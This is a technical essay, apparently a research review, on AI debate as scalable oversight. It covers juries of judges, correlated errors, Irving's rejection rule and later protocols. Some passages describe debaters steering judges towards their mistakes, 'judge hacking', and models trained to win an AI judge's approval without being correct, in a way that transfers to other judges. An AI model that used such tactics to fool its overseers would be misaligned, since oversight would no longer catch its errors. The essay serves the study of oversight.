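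To use this rule, someone has to know how accurate each judge is. Abramowitz and colleagues consider a chair who estimates each expert's accuracy by how often the expert would agree with the chair. In their example, a chair who is right only 60% of the time still brings the group to 89.8% accuracy. By the same formula, a chair who is right 40% of the time would reverse every weight, and the group would be right about 10% of the time. A question that misleads most judges may well mislead the chair too.

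Some juries give scores instead of votes. *RoPoLL*, a 2026 proposal for combining AI judges' scores, shows that a single corrupted judge can shift an ordinary average by any amount. Its more robust average tolerates corruption in up to half the jury. Beyond that point, it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the larger group is mistaken.

### Judges who err together

Jury theorems usually assume independence, but judges with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. Let p now be the average error rate over many questions, and let ρ be the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. The share of wrong rulings in a jury of k then has the variance

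p(1 − p)/k × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as the jury grows. Otherwise it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. Dividing p(1 − p) by the whole expression gives the number of independent judges that would produce the same variance:

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.2, a jury of 20 is worth about 4.2 independent judges and a jury of 100 about 4.8. No jury, however large, is worth more than 1/ρ = 5.

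This cap applies to how much the vote share varies and doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. Suppose judges are wrong 30% of the time on average, with ρ = 0.2. These figures could arise if all judges are wrong on the same 8% of questions and 24% of judges are wrong on each of the others. The majority of a very large jury would then be wrong 8% of the time. The same figures could arise if 60% of judges are wrong on each of 32% of questions and 16% are wrong on each of the others. The majority would then be wrong 32% of the time, slightly more often than a single judge.

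In both cases, the judges rule independently once the question is fixed, so their errors correlate only because some questions are harder than others. A low correlation can therefore be misleading when a debater chooses the question. In the example with ten deceptive routines, ρ is about 0.026, which suggests a large jury could be worth up to 39 independent judges. Bob would still win 97% of the time on any of those routines.

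Judges who rule on a whole transcript share the same evidence as well as the same question. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's independence assumption fails when all jurors see the same evidence, as they do in a courtroom. If that evidence is misleading, additional jurors will mostly reach the wrong verdict too. In a debate, the shared evidence is a transcript in which one side may be trying to mislead the judges.

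Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between independence and competence. One way to understand this is that votes are independent only once we hold fixed everything that sways all the voters, including whatever makes a question deceptive. But with those features fixed, voters are no longer competent on some questions. Their revised theorem (2012) has the more modest conclusion that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". Even this requires suitable premises, since in the second case above a large jury did worse than one judge. A debater who seeks out deceptive questions makes such cases more common.

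### Human juries

Carro and colleagues ran the most direct test of juries in debate. Their five human experiments yielded 507 decisions about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For example, they chose whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for exploratory research. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

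Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who judged such a debate alone. To study voting, Carro and colleagues afterwards took people from three of the experiments and formed 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. The majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The increase from before to after the debate was statistically significant with both voting methods.

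The juries voted before and after the debate, so these increases of nearly 20 points measure how the debate changed their verdicts, not how much a jury improves on one judge. Individuals in the three experiments were right about 59% of the time after the debate. If three such judges err independently, their majority should be right about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what the simple vote achieved. With only 72 groups, though, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so voting may have added nothing. Weighting votes by confidence produced the right verdict in only two more of the 72 groups than the simple vote did.

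After the debate, the simple majority was right 83% of the time in groups where most members had started with the true general belief. In groups where most had started with the false one, debate weakened the shared mistake but did not remove it, and the majority's accuracy rose from 19% to only 42%.

In these experiments, more confident judgements were more likely to be correct. In a pooled sample, 61% of all judgements after a debate were correct, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. This gives some support for weighting votes by confidence. The pattern may not hold elsewhere, since the most confident judges in Liu and colleagues' detective stories were right less than half the time.

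Discussion made people more confident without making them more accurate. In one experiment, two to four judges talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71, while accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each person talked with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

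### AI juries

More AI judges did not reliably help either. Carro and colleagues built juries of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each told to start from either the true or the false general belief. Each debate went to both a jury with a true-belief majority and one with a false-belief majority, and the majority was always by one judge. After the debate, simple voting was right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven, with no significant difference.

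The averages combine two kinds of jury that performed very differently. With three judges, the vote was right 95% of the time when most had started from the true belief, and 12% of the time when most had started from the false one. With seven, the figures were 92% and 21%. The researchers had decided in advance which side would have the majority, so additional judges had little chance to change the result. The experiment is good evidence that voting preserves a mistake most of the jury shares, but weaker evidence that jury size doesn't matter, because real juries would not be so carefully balanced.

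Weighting votes by confidence is risky for juries like these. Among copies that had started from the false belief, correct answers came with less confidence than wrong ones, so the weighting would discount an honest minority's votes on the questions where they were needed.

Diversity seemed to help when the judges discussed the case. Diverse juries drew on five different models and gave each judge a randomly assembled demographic profile. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member diverse juries from 58.3% to 64.3%. In seven-member juries of identical copies, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. That fall may be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes was clearly significant. Diverse juries were also more accurate before reading the debate (61.3% against 50.5%), which suggests that assigning false beliefs worked less well on some of the models. Carro and colleagues changed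 the models and the profiles together, so they can't say which helped, and they did not test voting without discussion in diverse juries.

A jury can lose a correct answer during discussion. In three-member juries of identical copies, judges in the minority switched sides 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the jury had to reach a consensus, the minority switched 54% of the time. Among the copies, minority judges who started from the true belief gave it up 26% of the time, compared with 18% for those who started from a false one. In diverse juries the pattern was reversed, at 19% and 26%, but the difference between the two kinds of jury was clearly more than chance only with seven judges. Wrong answers may have been more persuasive among the copies, or the copies may have been less willing to give up false beliefs.

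Forcing a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, because Carro and colleagues counted a jury that failed to agree as wrong. This happened in 4.1% of cases, enough to account for most of the drop.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested juries of small language models on a simpler task. The judges saw a reference answer and decided whether solutions to problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning were correct. The best single judge was right on 89.55% of 64,824 solutions. The ten possible juries of three drawn from the five best judges were right on between 88.82% and 89.61%. The best jury's lead of 0.06 percentage points over the best single judge is well within the margin of error.

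If that jury's errors had been independent, it would have been right about 97% of the time. Laddha and colleagues conclude that the best judges make mostly the same mistakes. Some of these may not be real mistakes, because an automatic procedure marked each solution, and the researchers acknowledge that it can misclassify answers. The best judges all scored close to 79.5% on one set of sentence-completion problems, which might happen if the marking was at fault. All five also came from just two model families, and judges from a wider mix might have shared fewer mistakes.

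Laddha and colleagues also let three judges criticise one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. In every combination they tested at the standard length, the jury was less accurate than its best member alone. Three copies of one model fell from 87.8% to 87.0%, and the best mixed jury scored 84.5%. A bare verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to examine, so a confident judge who is wrong may persuade one who was right. These results aren't evidence against debate between opposing debaters, where the judge takes no part in the argument.

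Using models from different companies may not make errors independent. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the Gemini and Opus judges both leaned towards accepting wrong answers, and both rejected right answers in fewer than 5% of cases whenever they had read a debater's arguments. They may not have accepted the same wrong answers, but both could favour a dishonest Alice. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) suggests more generally that shared data and training methods may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of people.

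### Juries against a debater who steers

Asking the same judge about different evidence may help more than repeating the same question. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a follow-up to Irving and colleagues' experiment with a judge who sees only a few pixels of an image. As the AI systems choosing the pixels became more capable, accuracy fell under consultancy but held steady under debate. However, debate barely beat simply combining the same judge's rulings on many random selections of pixels. Random selections work well for images because clues to the right answer are spread over many pixels. They would help little in the password example, where the leak is in a single routine.

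The jury experiments have not tested juries against debaters who choose the question. Carro and colleagues assigned the debaters fixed statements, so, as they acknowledge, their results concern average performance and not the worst claims a debater could reach. They say that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) consider this worst case crucial in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, which calls for solutions to the problem. Voudouris and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce judge hacking, but they predict that a majority vote will preserve a bias most of the jury shares, even if the jury is larger. They leave open how best to use confidence, diversity, discussion and mixed juries of people and AI systems.

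Training could also produce arguments that work on judges the debater wasn't trained against. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained language models on school mathematics using an AI judge with no access to the correct answers. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Zhou found that the errors transfer to other judges, and concludes that the models had not merely exploited the internals of one judge. The experiment had no opposing debater, which might have exposed some of the false solutions. But if such errors also transfer among the members of a jury, a debater that has learned to fool one of them will win several votes.

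## Letting a debater strike out suspect answers

A majority vote preserves any mistake that most judges share. In May 2025, Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 debate paper, proposed a different defence in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He would let the attacking debater overrule a small share of the judge's answers, so that a claim is accepted only if it is still supported after those answers are overruled.

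The exhaustive process behind a debate can overcome random noise by repeating a question enough times, but it can avoid a systematic error only by asking different questions. Irving thinks this is a lot to demand of the process. He would rather start with one that is safe if judges make no mistakes, or only random ones, and then change the debate so that it also withstands a limited number of systematic mistakes. In another comment, he describes this as shifting some of the load from the underlying process to the protocol.

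### The ε-fraction assumption

The limit on systematic mistakes takes the form

Pr(H is wrong on x) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

where μ is a probability distribution over the set X of possible questions. If there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, the judge is wrong on at most 100 of them, and nobody has to know in advance which ones. Because H can answer at random, "wrong" needs a definition. One natural choice is that H's most common answer is wrong, since voting can deal with the other errors.

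The proofs about debate effectively assume that ε is zero at the leaves, and the example with 1,024 routines needed an error rate of about 0.005%. A limit of 1% is much easier to test. About 300 randomly sampled rulings without a mistake would support it, compared with 60,000 for the 0.005% rate, provided someone can recognise a mistake.

The assumption concerns only errors in unknown places. If a company knows that its judges are unreliable about encryption, it can send those questions to specialists. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on Irving's post, argues for a much more complex theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and some of these influences produce errors in a predictable direction. A company can let tired judges rest, but it can't so easily remove the effects of a debater's manipulation.

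### Bob's rejection rule

Irving gives Bob, who attacks Alice's claim, an extra move, which is to choose a classifier

R: X → {0, 1}

The classifier "fires" on a question x if R(x) = 1. Two rules govern its use:

- **Rewrite:** if the debate puts x to the judge and R(x) = 1, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.
- **Infrequent:** R may fire on at most a share ε of questions, so Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε for x drawn from μ.

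Suppose Alice's claim is false, but the judge's mistakes would let her win. If the ε-fraction assumption holds, Bob can make R fire on exactly the questions the judge gets wrong and correct those answers. The debate then runs as if the judge made no mistakes, and an honest Bob wins. In the password example, R fires on routine 700, and Bob overrules the judge.

A dishonest Bob can use the same power against true claims. He looks for a set of questions, with a total weight of at most ε, whose answers he could change to defeat Alice's argument. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Bob finds such a set whenever one exists, and wins. If none exists, no permitted classifier can stop Alice. She therefore wins exactly when she has an argument that still holds despite errors on any ε share of the questions.

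That argument may consist of several alternatives. In the detailed version of the protocol, Bob commits to R before the debate, so Alice can choose her argument knowing where R applies. If she has 101 arguments that share no questions, Bob cannot spoil them all with 100 rewritten answers, even if a single one is enough to spoil an argument.

The judge's own mistakes also count against Alice. If the judge is wrong on 1% of questions and Bob rewrites another 1%, up to 2% of the answers may be wrong. To be sure of winning with a true claim, Alice needs an argument that still holds with that many wrong answers.

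A win for Bob doesn't show that a claim is false, because the claim may be true but rest on too few answers. A company could run a second debate in which Alice defends the opposite claim. If she loses both debates, the question remains unsettled.

### How widely Alice must spread her support

With 10,000 equally weighted questions and ε = 1%, Bob can rewrite 100 answers. The table shows how many he needs to rewrite to defeat different arguments.

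| Alice's argument | Rewrites Bob needs | Does it survive 100? |
|---|---|---|
| All of 50 leaves must be true, and the judge upholds all 50 | 1 | No |
| Any one of 50 leaves is enough, and the judge upholds all 50 | 50 | No |
| Most of 201 leaves must be true, and the judge upholds all 201 | 101 | Yes |
| Most of 1,001 leaves must be true, and the judge upholds 601 | 101 | Yes |

Bob can rewrite up to 100 leaves, so he can defeat any argument that rests on only 50, however it combines them. The 201 leaves in the third row are enough only if the judge answers them all correctly. If the judge might already be wrong about 100 leaves, Alice needs 401.

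Extra leaves help less when a claim has many necessary parts. Suppose a claim has n parts, and Alice supports each part with a majority of a separate set of leaves. At least one of these sets has no more than 1/n of the total weight, and Bob can defeat that part by rewriting half of its leaves. At ε = 1%, he can therefore defeat any such claim with 50 or more parts. The claim that a program never leaks a password has 1,024 parts, so Alice could defend it this way only if ε were below about 0.05%. If judges were wrong on 15% of questions, roughly the rate Ought's experiment suggests, she could defend claims with at most three parts this way.

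Claims with many separate lines of evidence do best under the rule. For example, the claim that smoking causes lung cancer rests on studies of different populations, animal experiments and chemistry, so it would survive the loss of many individual findings. A long mathematical proof usually wouldn't survive such losses, because each step depends on earlier ones. A claim about who was in a room on a certain night wouldn't either, if there was only one witness.

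Chen and colleagues suggest that people could make many tasks robust by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Asking more people the same question does not help against Bob's rule R, because R applies to the question and Bob can rewrite every answer to it. Rephrasing creates new questions that Bob would also have to strike out. But if a judge misunderstands the underlying facts, 201 versions of one question may produce 201 wrong answers. In a pool of 10,000 questions, that would be an error rate of 2%, so the ε-fraction assumption would be false.

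The difficulty is telling independent evidence from repetition. The Alignment Project, a research fund, lists this as an open problem and warns that human biases are highly correlated across time and judges. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* says that debate may not work for some research tasks, partly because there is no good way to combine correlated evidence.

Mathematical techniques can artificially spread a claim's support by encoding one problem as many algebraic questions. Irving, discussing a related protocol, cautions that this would always produce plenty of "independent evidence", so he considers it important to require that Alice know how to answer the questions correctly.

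Even a well-supported claim may depend on a single answer. According to The Alignment Project, most practical computations have at least one such point, such as the step where someone states what the problem means before gathering evidence. In the password example, the whole claim depends on the answer to what counts as the protected store. If Bob can rewrite that answer, he doesn't need to dispute any of the routines.

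### Natural and induced distributions

The example gave every question equal weight, but a real protocol needs a particular μ. Irving distinguishes two candidates, the natural distribution of questions that people normally face and the induced distribution of questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well.

Suppose a judge is wrong on 10,000 of a million ordinary questions that people face equally often. Its error rate on the natural distribution is 1%, but trained debaters could send it only those 10,000 questions, which would raise its error rate to 100% on the questions it receives. Irving concludes that reliability on ordinary questions isn't enough to make a debate safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts a similar effect in AI-generated research, where optimisation would concentrate mistakes among those that human reviewers are least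 likely to catch.

Neither choice of μ makes Bob's rule work in this example. If the limit on R refers to the natural distribution, Bob may strike out 10,000 questions. That covers all the judge's mistakes, so false claims lose, but it also covers every question that reaches the judge, so true claims lose too and the debate can't establish anything that depends on human answers. If the limit refers to the induced distribution, Bob may strike out only 100 of the 10,000 questions, which leaves 9,900 mistakes for a dishonest Alice to use.

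In a milder case, a tenth of the questions in debates would come from the 10,000 that the judge gets wrong, and the judge would answer the rest correctly, so the induced error rate would be 10%. Setting ε to 10% would let Bob strike out all the mistakes, but it would also let a dishonest Bob defeat any claim with five or more separately supported parts.

Although developers may not know the natural distribution, they can always find out the induced one by observing trained debaters, but it changes as the debaters learn. Irving notes that the ε-fraction assumption is still an assumption for both distributions.

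### Using a saved copy of Bob as the classifier

The classifier R has to cover every possible question, which makes it far too large to write down. If questions are 1,000 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, and R needs a bit for each. The PSPACE theorem covers only debates with moves of polynomial length, so it doesn't apply if Bob has to submit R as a move.

Irving suggests replacing the written classifier with a saved copy of Bob, which he calls Cliff. This adapts cross-examination from doubly-efficient debate. If the developers know μ and accept the ε-fraction assumption for it, the protocol runs as follows:

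1. The debate starts with a question x.
2. The developers save a snapshot of Bob at this point. To find out whether R fires on a question y, they restore the snapshot and ask Cliff whether to reject y. They restore it again before each new question.
3. They draw questions at random from μ and ask Cliff about each one, to check that it does not reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate x. Whenever the debate puts a question to the judge that Cliff rejects, Bob may set the answer.

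Restoring the snapshot stops Cliff from adapting its answers to earlier questions. Otherwise, Cliff could reject very few questions during the check and many more during the debate. Alice and Bob both continue from a point after the snapshot, so they are supposed to know what Cliff will do, which lets Alice avoid questions Cliff would reject.

The check in step 3 needs no human rulings, so the developers can use a large sample. Among 10,000 random questions, a Cliff that rejects 1% will reject about 100, usually within 20 either way, and one that rejects 2% will reject about 200. The developers could set the cut-off at 150 and almost never confuse the two.

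Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use a similar method in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* to question a single untrusted AI system. They emphasise that their guarantee fails if the system can store information somewhere that the developers do not also rewind. Cliff would need the same isolation, because it could otherwise learn from a shared file or notes which questions it had already answered.

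Irving acknowledges that Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard. Bob may discover only late in the debate that the name "secure write" misleads judges. Cliff can examine a question about that function when it comes up, but Cliff was saved at the start and has no record of the debate, so it can't tell how much depends on the answer. It therefore needs a general policy for deciding which suspect questions to reject without exceeding the limit.

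False alarms make this harder. In an earlier example, Bob's model of the judge flagged half of the judge's mistakes and 1% of the correct answers. If the judge is wrong on 1% of questions, a Cliff with the same ability would reject about 1.5% of all questions (0.5% + 0.99%). This exceeds a 1% limit even though Cliff misses half of the mistakes. In practice, ε would have to allow for Cliff's errors as well as the judge's.

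Irving considers building Cliff gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but doesn't know how to do it, because different branches may put the same questions to the judge. Suppose Bob divides his 1% limit equally between the two halves of the program, and both halves may depend on whether "secure write" stays inside the protected store. It is unclear which half's share striking out that question should count against, and Cliff must not reject the question in one half and accept it in the other.

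The proposal is also less certain when the debaters have limited computing power, because they can consider only sets of errors that have an efficient description. "Every routine that calls a function with a misleading name" is such a set, but thousands of unrelated errors may not be. Irving's intuition is that theorists can still prove something meaningful here, though he isn't confident. Errors without a pattern are also harder for a dishonest Alice to find, but she needs only one usable error, and Cliff has to recognise whichever one she finds.

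### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, raised two objections in a comment on Irving's post. The first concerns how to choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that researchers can verify by experiment, but many questions developers would ask a human judge have no known right answers. Without known answers, Dai doesn't see how an experiment could establish the judge's error rate.

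Irving replied with two options. In some cases, developers can get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as a larger team of experts with more time. If they also know μ, which he says is hard, they can compare these answers with the usual ones to roughly estimate ε. The other option is to choose ε based on what is competitive instead of what is safe. Developers would raise ε until the debates stopped making progress on the task, then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this "isn't amazing", but expects developers will have to set many safety parameters this way.

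The first option works for mistakes that come from haste or lack of expertise, but it misses those that persist despite careful work. Suppose ordinary judges are wrong on 3% of questions, and an expert team corrects two-thirds of these mistakes but shares the rest. Comparing their answers would suggest an error rate of 2%. This underestimate might be tolerable, because Bob chooses R after seeing the question under debate and needs to cover only the mistakes Alice could use there. However, experts make the remaining mistakes too, so a debater that learns to persuade careful judges would probably find them.

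The second option finds the largest ε that allows progress, which may be smaller than the judge's error rate. If useful arguments in some field can withstand errors on only 0.5% of questions, tuning will lead to an ε of about 0.5%, even if judges there are wrong 3% of the time. Using this ε is still reasonable, because a larger ε lets Bob correct more mistakes. But developers need a way to recognise progress, and in AI safety research, the example Irving gives, a protocol that accepts more false results could look more productive. Irving has remarked that many organisations plan to use scalable oversight to automate safety research, and that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

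Dai's second objection is an analogy, and he was unsure how relevant it is. He replaces the human judge with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given computer program will eventually stop, which no ordinary program can do in every case. Alice and Bob debate whether a program T stops, and μ gives all programs equal weight. Bob can then strike out every oracle answer that bears on T, because those answers concern only a tiny fraction of all programs. Alice loses unless she can settle the question without the oracle.

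Even at a length of only 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ programs. If the answers for a billion of them were relevant to T, they would make up less than a billionth of a trillionth of the total, while Bob could strike out 1%. Most questions about a particular contract or piece of software are similarly rare among all questions people might ask. The objection therefore seems decisive against a μ that covers a very broad range of questions, at least if Bob can choose R for each debate.

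Irving's reply deals only with the choice of ε. Dai had asked whether Bob picks the classifier after seeing the main question, and in the protocol with Cliff he does. Making Bob choose one R in advance for all future debates would answer part of the objection. A dishonest Bob could no longer aim all his rewrites at T. An honest Bob could still cover all the judge's mistakes, since their total weight is at most ε. But Cliff's task would be even harder, because it would have to recognise the judge's mistakes on every topic and stay within the limit. Claims with many necessary parts would also remain vulnerable, since R would probably flag at least one of 1,024 leaves.

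Developers could also choose a narrower μ, such as the questions relevant to T. Bob could then strike out only 1% of those questions, and an argument with widely spread support could survive. But developers would have to show that judges are wrong on at most 1% of those questions, and the questions may be much harder than average.

### Later theorems and experiments

No published theorem or experiment appears to address Bob's rejection rule itself. The Alignment Project, citing Irving's post, lists an open problem for a later debate protocol: whether the debater who assesses Alice's claims could block questions that exploit systematic human bias.

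The closest results concern a single AI system with no opponent. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a share ε of the oracle's answers cannot change its output. A dishonest system has to falsify more than that share to make a robust computation appear to give a false result, so a verifier can catch it by checking a random sample of answers. At ε = 1%, 300 checks would have about a 95% chance of finding a false answer. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that such a method cannot work for every computation, because some depend on every answer being right. Claims that depend on every answer also fail under Bob's rule.

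As in doubly-efficient debate, the human answers count as correct by definition, and the falsified answers come from the AI system. But robustness also limits the effect of human error. Suppose that judges are wrong on at most a share ε of the questions that an ε-robust computation would ask if it received only correct answers. Its output is then the same as if the judges never made mistakes. Here μ is the list of questions that the computation asks. A fixed procedure determines that list, so a debater cannot steer it towards questions the judge is likely to get wrong. However, someone must write a robust procedure beforehand, and the judges must be reliable on the questions it asks.

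Guan and colleagues made this approach more efficient and tested it on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a six-pixel classifier like the one in the 2018 experiment. Each computation ran the classifier on many random selections of pixels from one image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a certain digit. The largest computations required about 67 million questions to the classifier, but checking the result required only about 80. The median across all sizes was about 76.

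The number is low because the evidence in an image is spread widely across it. The experiment allowed a one in 2⁴⁰ chance, or about one in a trillion, of accepting a false result. 76 random checks can achieve this only if a false result requires wrong answers to roughly 30% of the questions. At ε = 1%, the same certainty would take about 2,800 checks. The experiment treated the classifier's answers as correct, so it shows that the checking is efficient but not that the vote identified the right digit.

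*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for human error more directly. In its model, a person checks an AI system's claims over several rounds, and the guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly in each round. Anyone applying the model has to supply both rates for their case, so Dai's first objection applies as well. The bounds on these rates must also hold for the checks that actually take place, which may be harder to ensure if the AI system can influence what the person checks.

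## Limiting how much any one answer can matter

Bob's rejection rule protects a debate by letting him overrule some of the judge's answers. Other proposals keep all of the judge's answers but restrict the questions or arguments, so that small errors can have only small effects.

### Averaging answers that vary

Doubly-efficient debate has a version for judges whose answers vary by chance. Alice carries out the agreed procedure M one step at a time. When a step calls for human judgement, she states the probability that a person would say yes. In the caffeine review, she might say there is a three-quarters chance that a person would see a clear flaw in a certain study. If Bob disputes this, the verifier asks many raters, so that no single rater decides the outcome. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

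A sample of raters can't measure a probability exactly, so Alice can shade each of her numbers slightly without being caught. Over T steps, errors of about 1/T each can add up to a large change in the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require M to be K-Lipschitz at the oracle O, which means that for any other oracle O′,

supₓ |P[Mᴼ(x) = 1] − P[Mᴼ′(x) = 1]| < K · sup_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

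Here "sup" is the largest difference, over all inputs x on the left and all questions z on the right. If no answer's probability changes by more than 0.1 percentage points, the probability that M outputs yes changes by less than K times 0.1 points.

Under this condition, Alice wins with a probability of at least 3/5 when her claim is true and at most 2/5 when it is false and Bob is honest. The number of human answers grows as K². Any procedure of T steps meets the condition for some K proportional to T, but the debate could then need about T² answers, more than M itself would use. The debate saves human work only if K grows more slowly than √T.

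Even with K = 1, the verifier collects about 20 million answers to check one probability to within 1/600, using the constants in the published protocol. Better constants would reduce this number, but by ordinary statistics that precision still takes several hundred thousand answers.

The table compares three ways of using human answers about the 1,024 routines in the password example. At first, people call every routine harmless. The last two columns show how far the probability that M calls the program safe can fall.

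| How M decides | Every "harmless" answer becomes 0.1 points less likely | The answer about one routine reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about one fixed routine | 0.1 points | 100 points |
| Asks about one routine picked at random | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Requires all 1,024 to be harmless | 64 points | 100 points |

Picking at random makes the verdict an average of all the answers, so no single answer has much influence. But K is about 1 for the first two procedures, even though one reversed answer can overturn the verdict in the first. The Lipschitz condition limits how much small shifts in probability can change the verdict, but it allows any change when one answer goes from certainly right to certainly wrong. It therefore handles noise but not shared bias. If nine-tenths of raters misjudge routine 700, Alice can correctly predict that they will, and she wins the dispute.

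For the third procedure, K is about 1,024 and K² is about a million. Asking people about every routine would take less work than holding this debate.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al.) applies a similar idea to recursive debate. It mainly addresses obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can locate the flaw. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice, the prover, decides where the debate goes next.

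1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob states the probability of yes. Alice receives a small reward, which is larger on average the more Bob's estimate favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. These probabilities imply a new estimate for the claim above. Alice gains if it differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
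5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
6. At the bottom, the judge rules on the leaf claim. Alice gains or loses according to the gap between the ruling and Bob's estimate.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise with each round.

Suppose Bob knows the program has exactly one leak but has no idea where. In an ordinary debate, he would have to guess the right half ten times in a row. Here, he can divide the probability equally between the two halves at every split, until he gives a single routine a 1 in 1,024 chance of leaking. If Alice leads him to a harmless routine, his estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so she gains almost nothing.

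Bob can use the same tactic dishonestly. If the program doesn't leak, he can claim that it does and spread the lie across so many subclaims that Alice can catch only a tiny error in any one of them. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument in which a large lie about the whole requires a noticeable lie about some part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split ρ-stable if the claim it supports has at most a ρε chance of coming out wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. This must hold for every ε and however the errors are correlated.

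For a claim about nine studies, ρ is the number of sound studies divided by the number that Bob must call unsound to defeat the claim:

| Claim | Sound studies | Studies Bob must deny | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the nine are sound | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Most of the nine are sound | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Most of the nine are sound | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| All nine are sound | 9 | 1 | 9 |

In the second row, Bob can deny two of the six sound studies, chosen at random. He is then wrong about each study with probability one-third, which Alice can easily expose. In the last row, he needs to be wrong about each study with probability only one-ninth.

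The main theorem guarantees an honest Alice a minimum expected payoff under two conditions. She must have a strategy that correctly answers the main question and every subclaim below it, and every split she might reach must be ρ-stable. In a debate of depth d, if each condition holds for a share 1 − γ of questions, then her expected payoff is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on at least a share 1 − 2γ of them, whatever Bob does.

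Neither condition is necessary for limiting a dishonest Alice. Whatever strategy she uses, some Bob with moderately more computing power can hold her average payoff to

P(Alice answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a margin that shrinks as Bob computes more. A second theorem concerns training that gets close enough to an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds. If each condition fails on at most a share δ/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions, Alice answers more than 1 − 5δ of them correctly.

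These guarantees are weak for arguments that need every part to be true. In the password example, each claim has two necessary halves, so ρ = 2 and an honest Alice can count on only 1/2,048, no better than in an ordinary debate where Bob picks his route at random. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the protocol, Beth Barnes pointed out that the original definition of stability excluded such arguments altogether. She also thought the protocol left the original problem unsolved, because it does not distinguish honest but fragile arguments from obfuscated ones.

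Large splits also raise the bound on Bob's computation, which grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its method for constructing him requires knowing the true answers, so developers have to hope that training finds him.

### What the protocol assumes about leaves

As in doubly-efficient debate, the human oracle's answers count as correct by definition. Stability limits the damage from errors in Bob's estimates, but the judge's final ruling has the highest stakes in the debate. With ρ = 3 and a depth of five, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average payoff of 1/729, while the last ruling can be worth up to 1. If, in more than one debate in 729, the judge accepted a leaf that Bob had correctly rated as almost certainly false, a dishonest Alice could gain more from those mistakes than an honest Alice is guaranteed.

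Bob could try to predict the judge's mistakes instead of giving his honest estimate. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, doubted that this would work. Steiner imagined people who find positive-sounding claims probable and negative-sounding ones improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can choose wordings that lead the judge to inconsistent answers. Bob loses at the leaf if he disagrees with the judge, but if he copies the judge, his estimates for the subclaims no longer fit his estimate for the claim above, and Alice benefits from the inconsistency.

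The theorem excludes this situation by deriving the correct answer to every larger claim from the answers at the leaves. Irving replied that systematic bias is a big issue and can make even the exhaustive process unsafe, before the debate protocol comes into play.

### An attempt to train it

Guan and Hou tried to train language models with this protocol on reading comprehension questions. The prover and the estimator both started as a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and more capable AI models ruled on the leaves by majority vote over several checks. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, updating the estimator every round to bring its probabilities closer to the leaf judge's rulings and the prover every fifth round.

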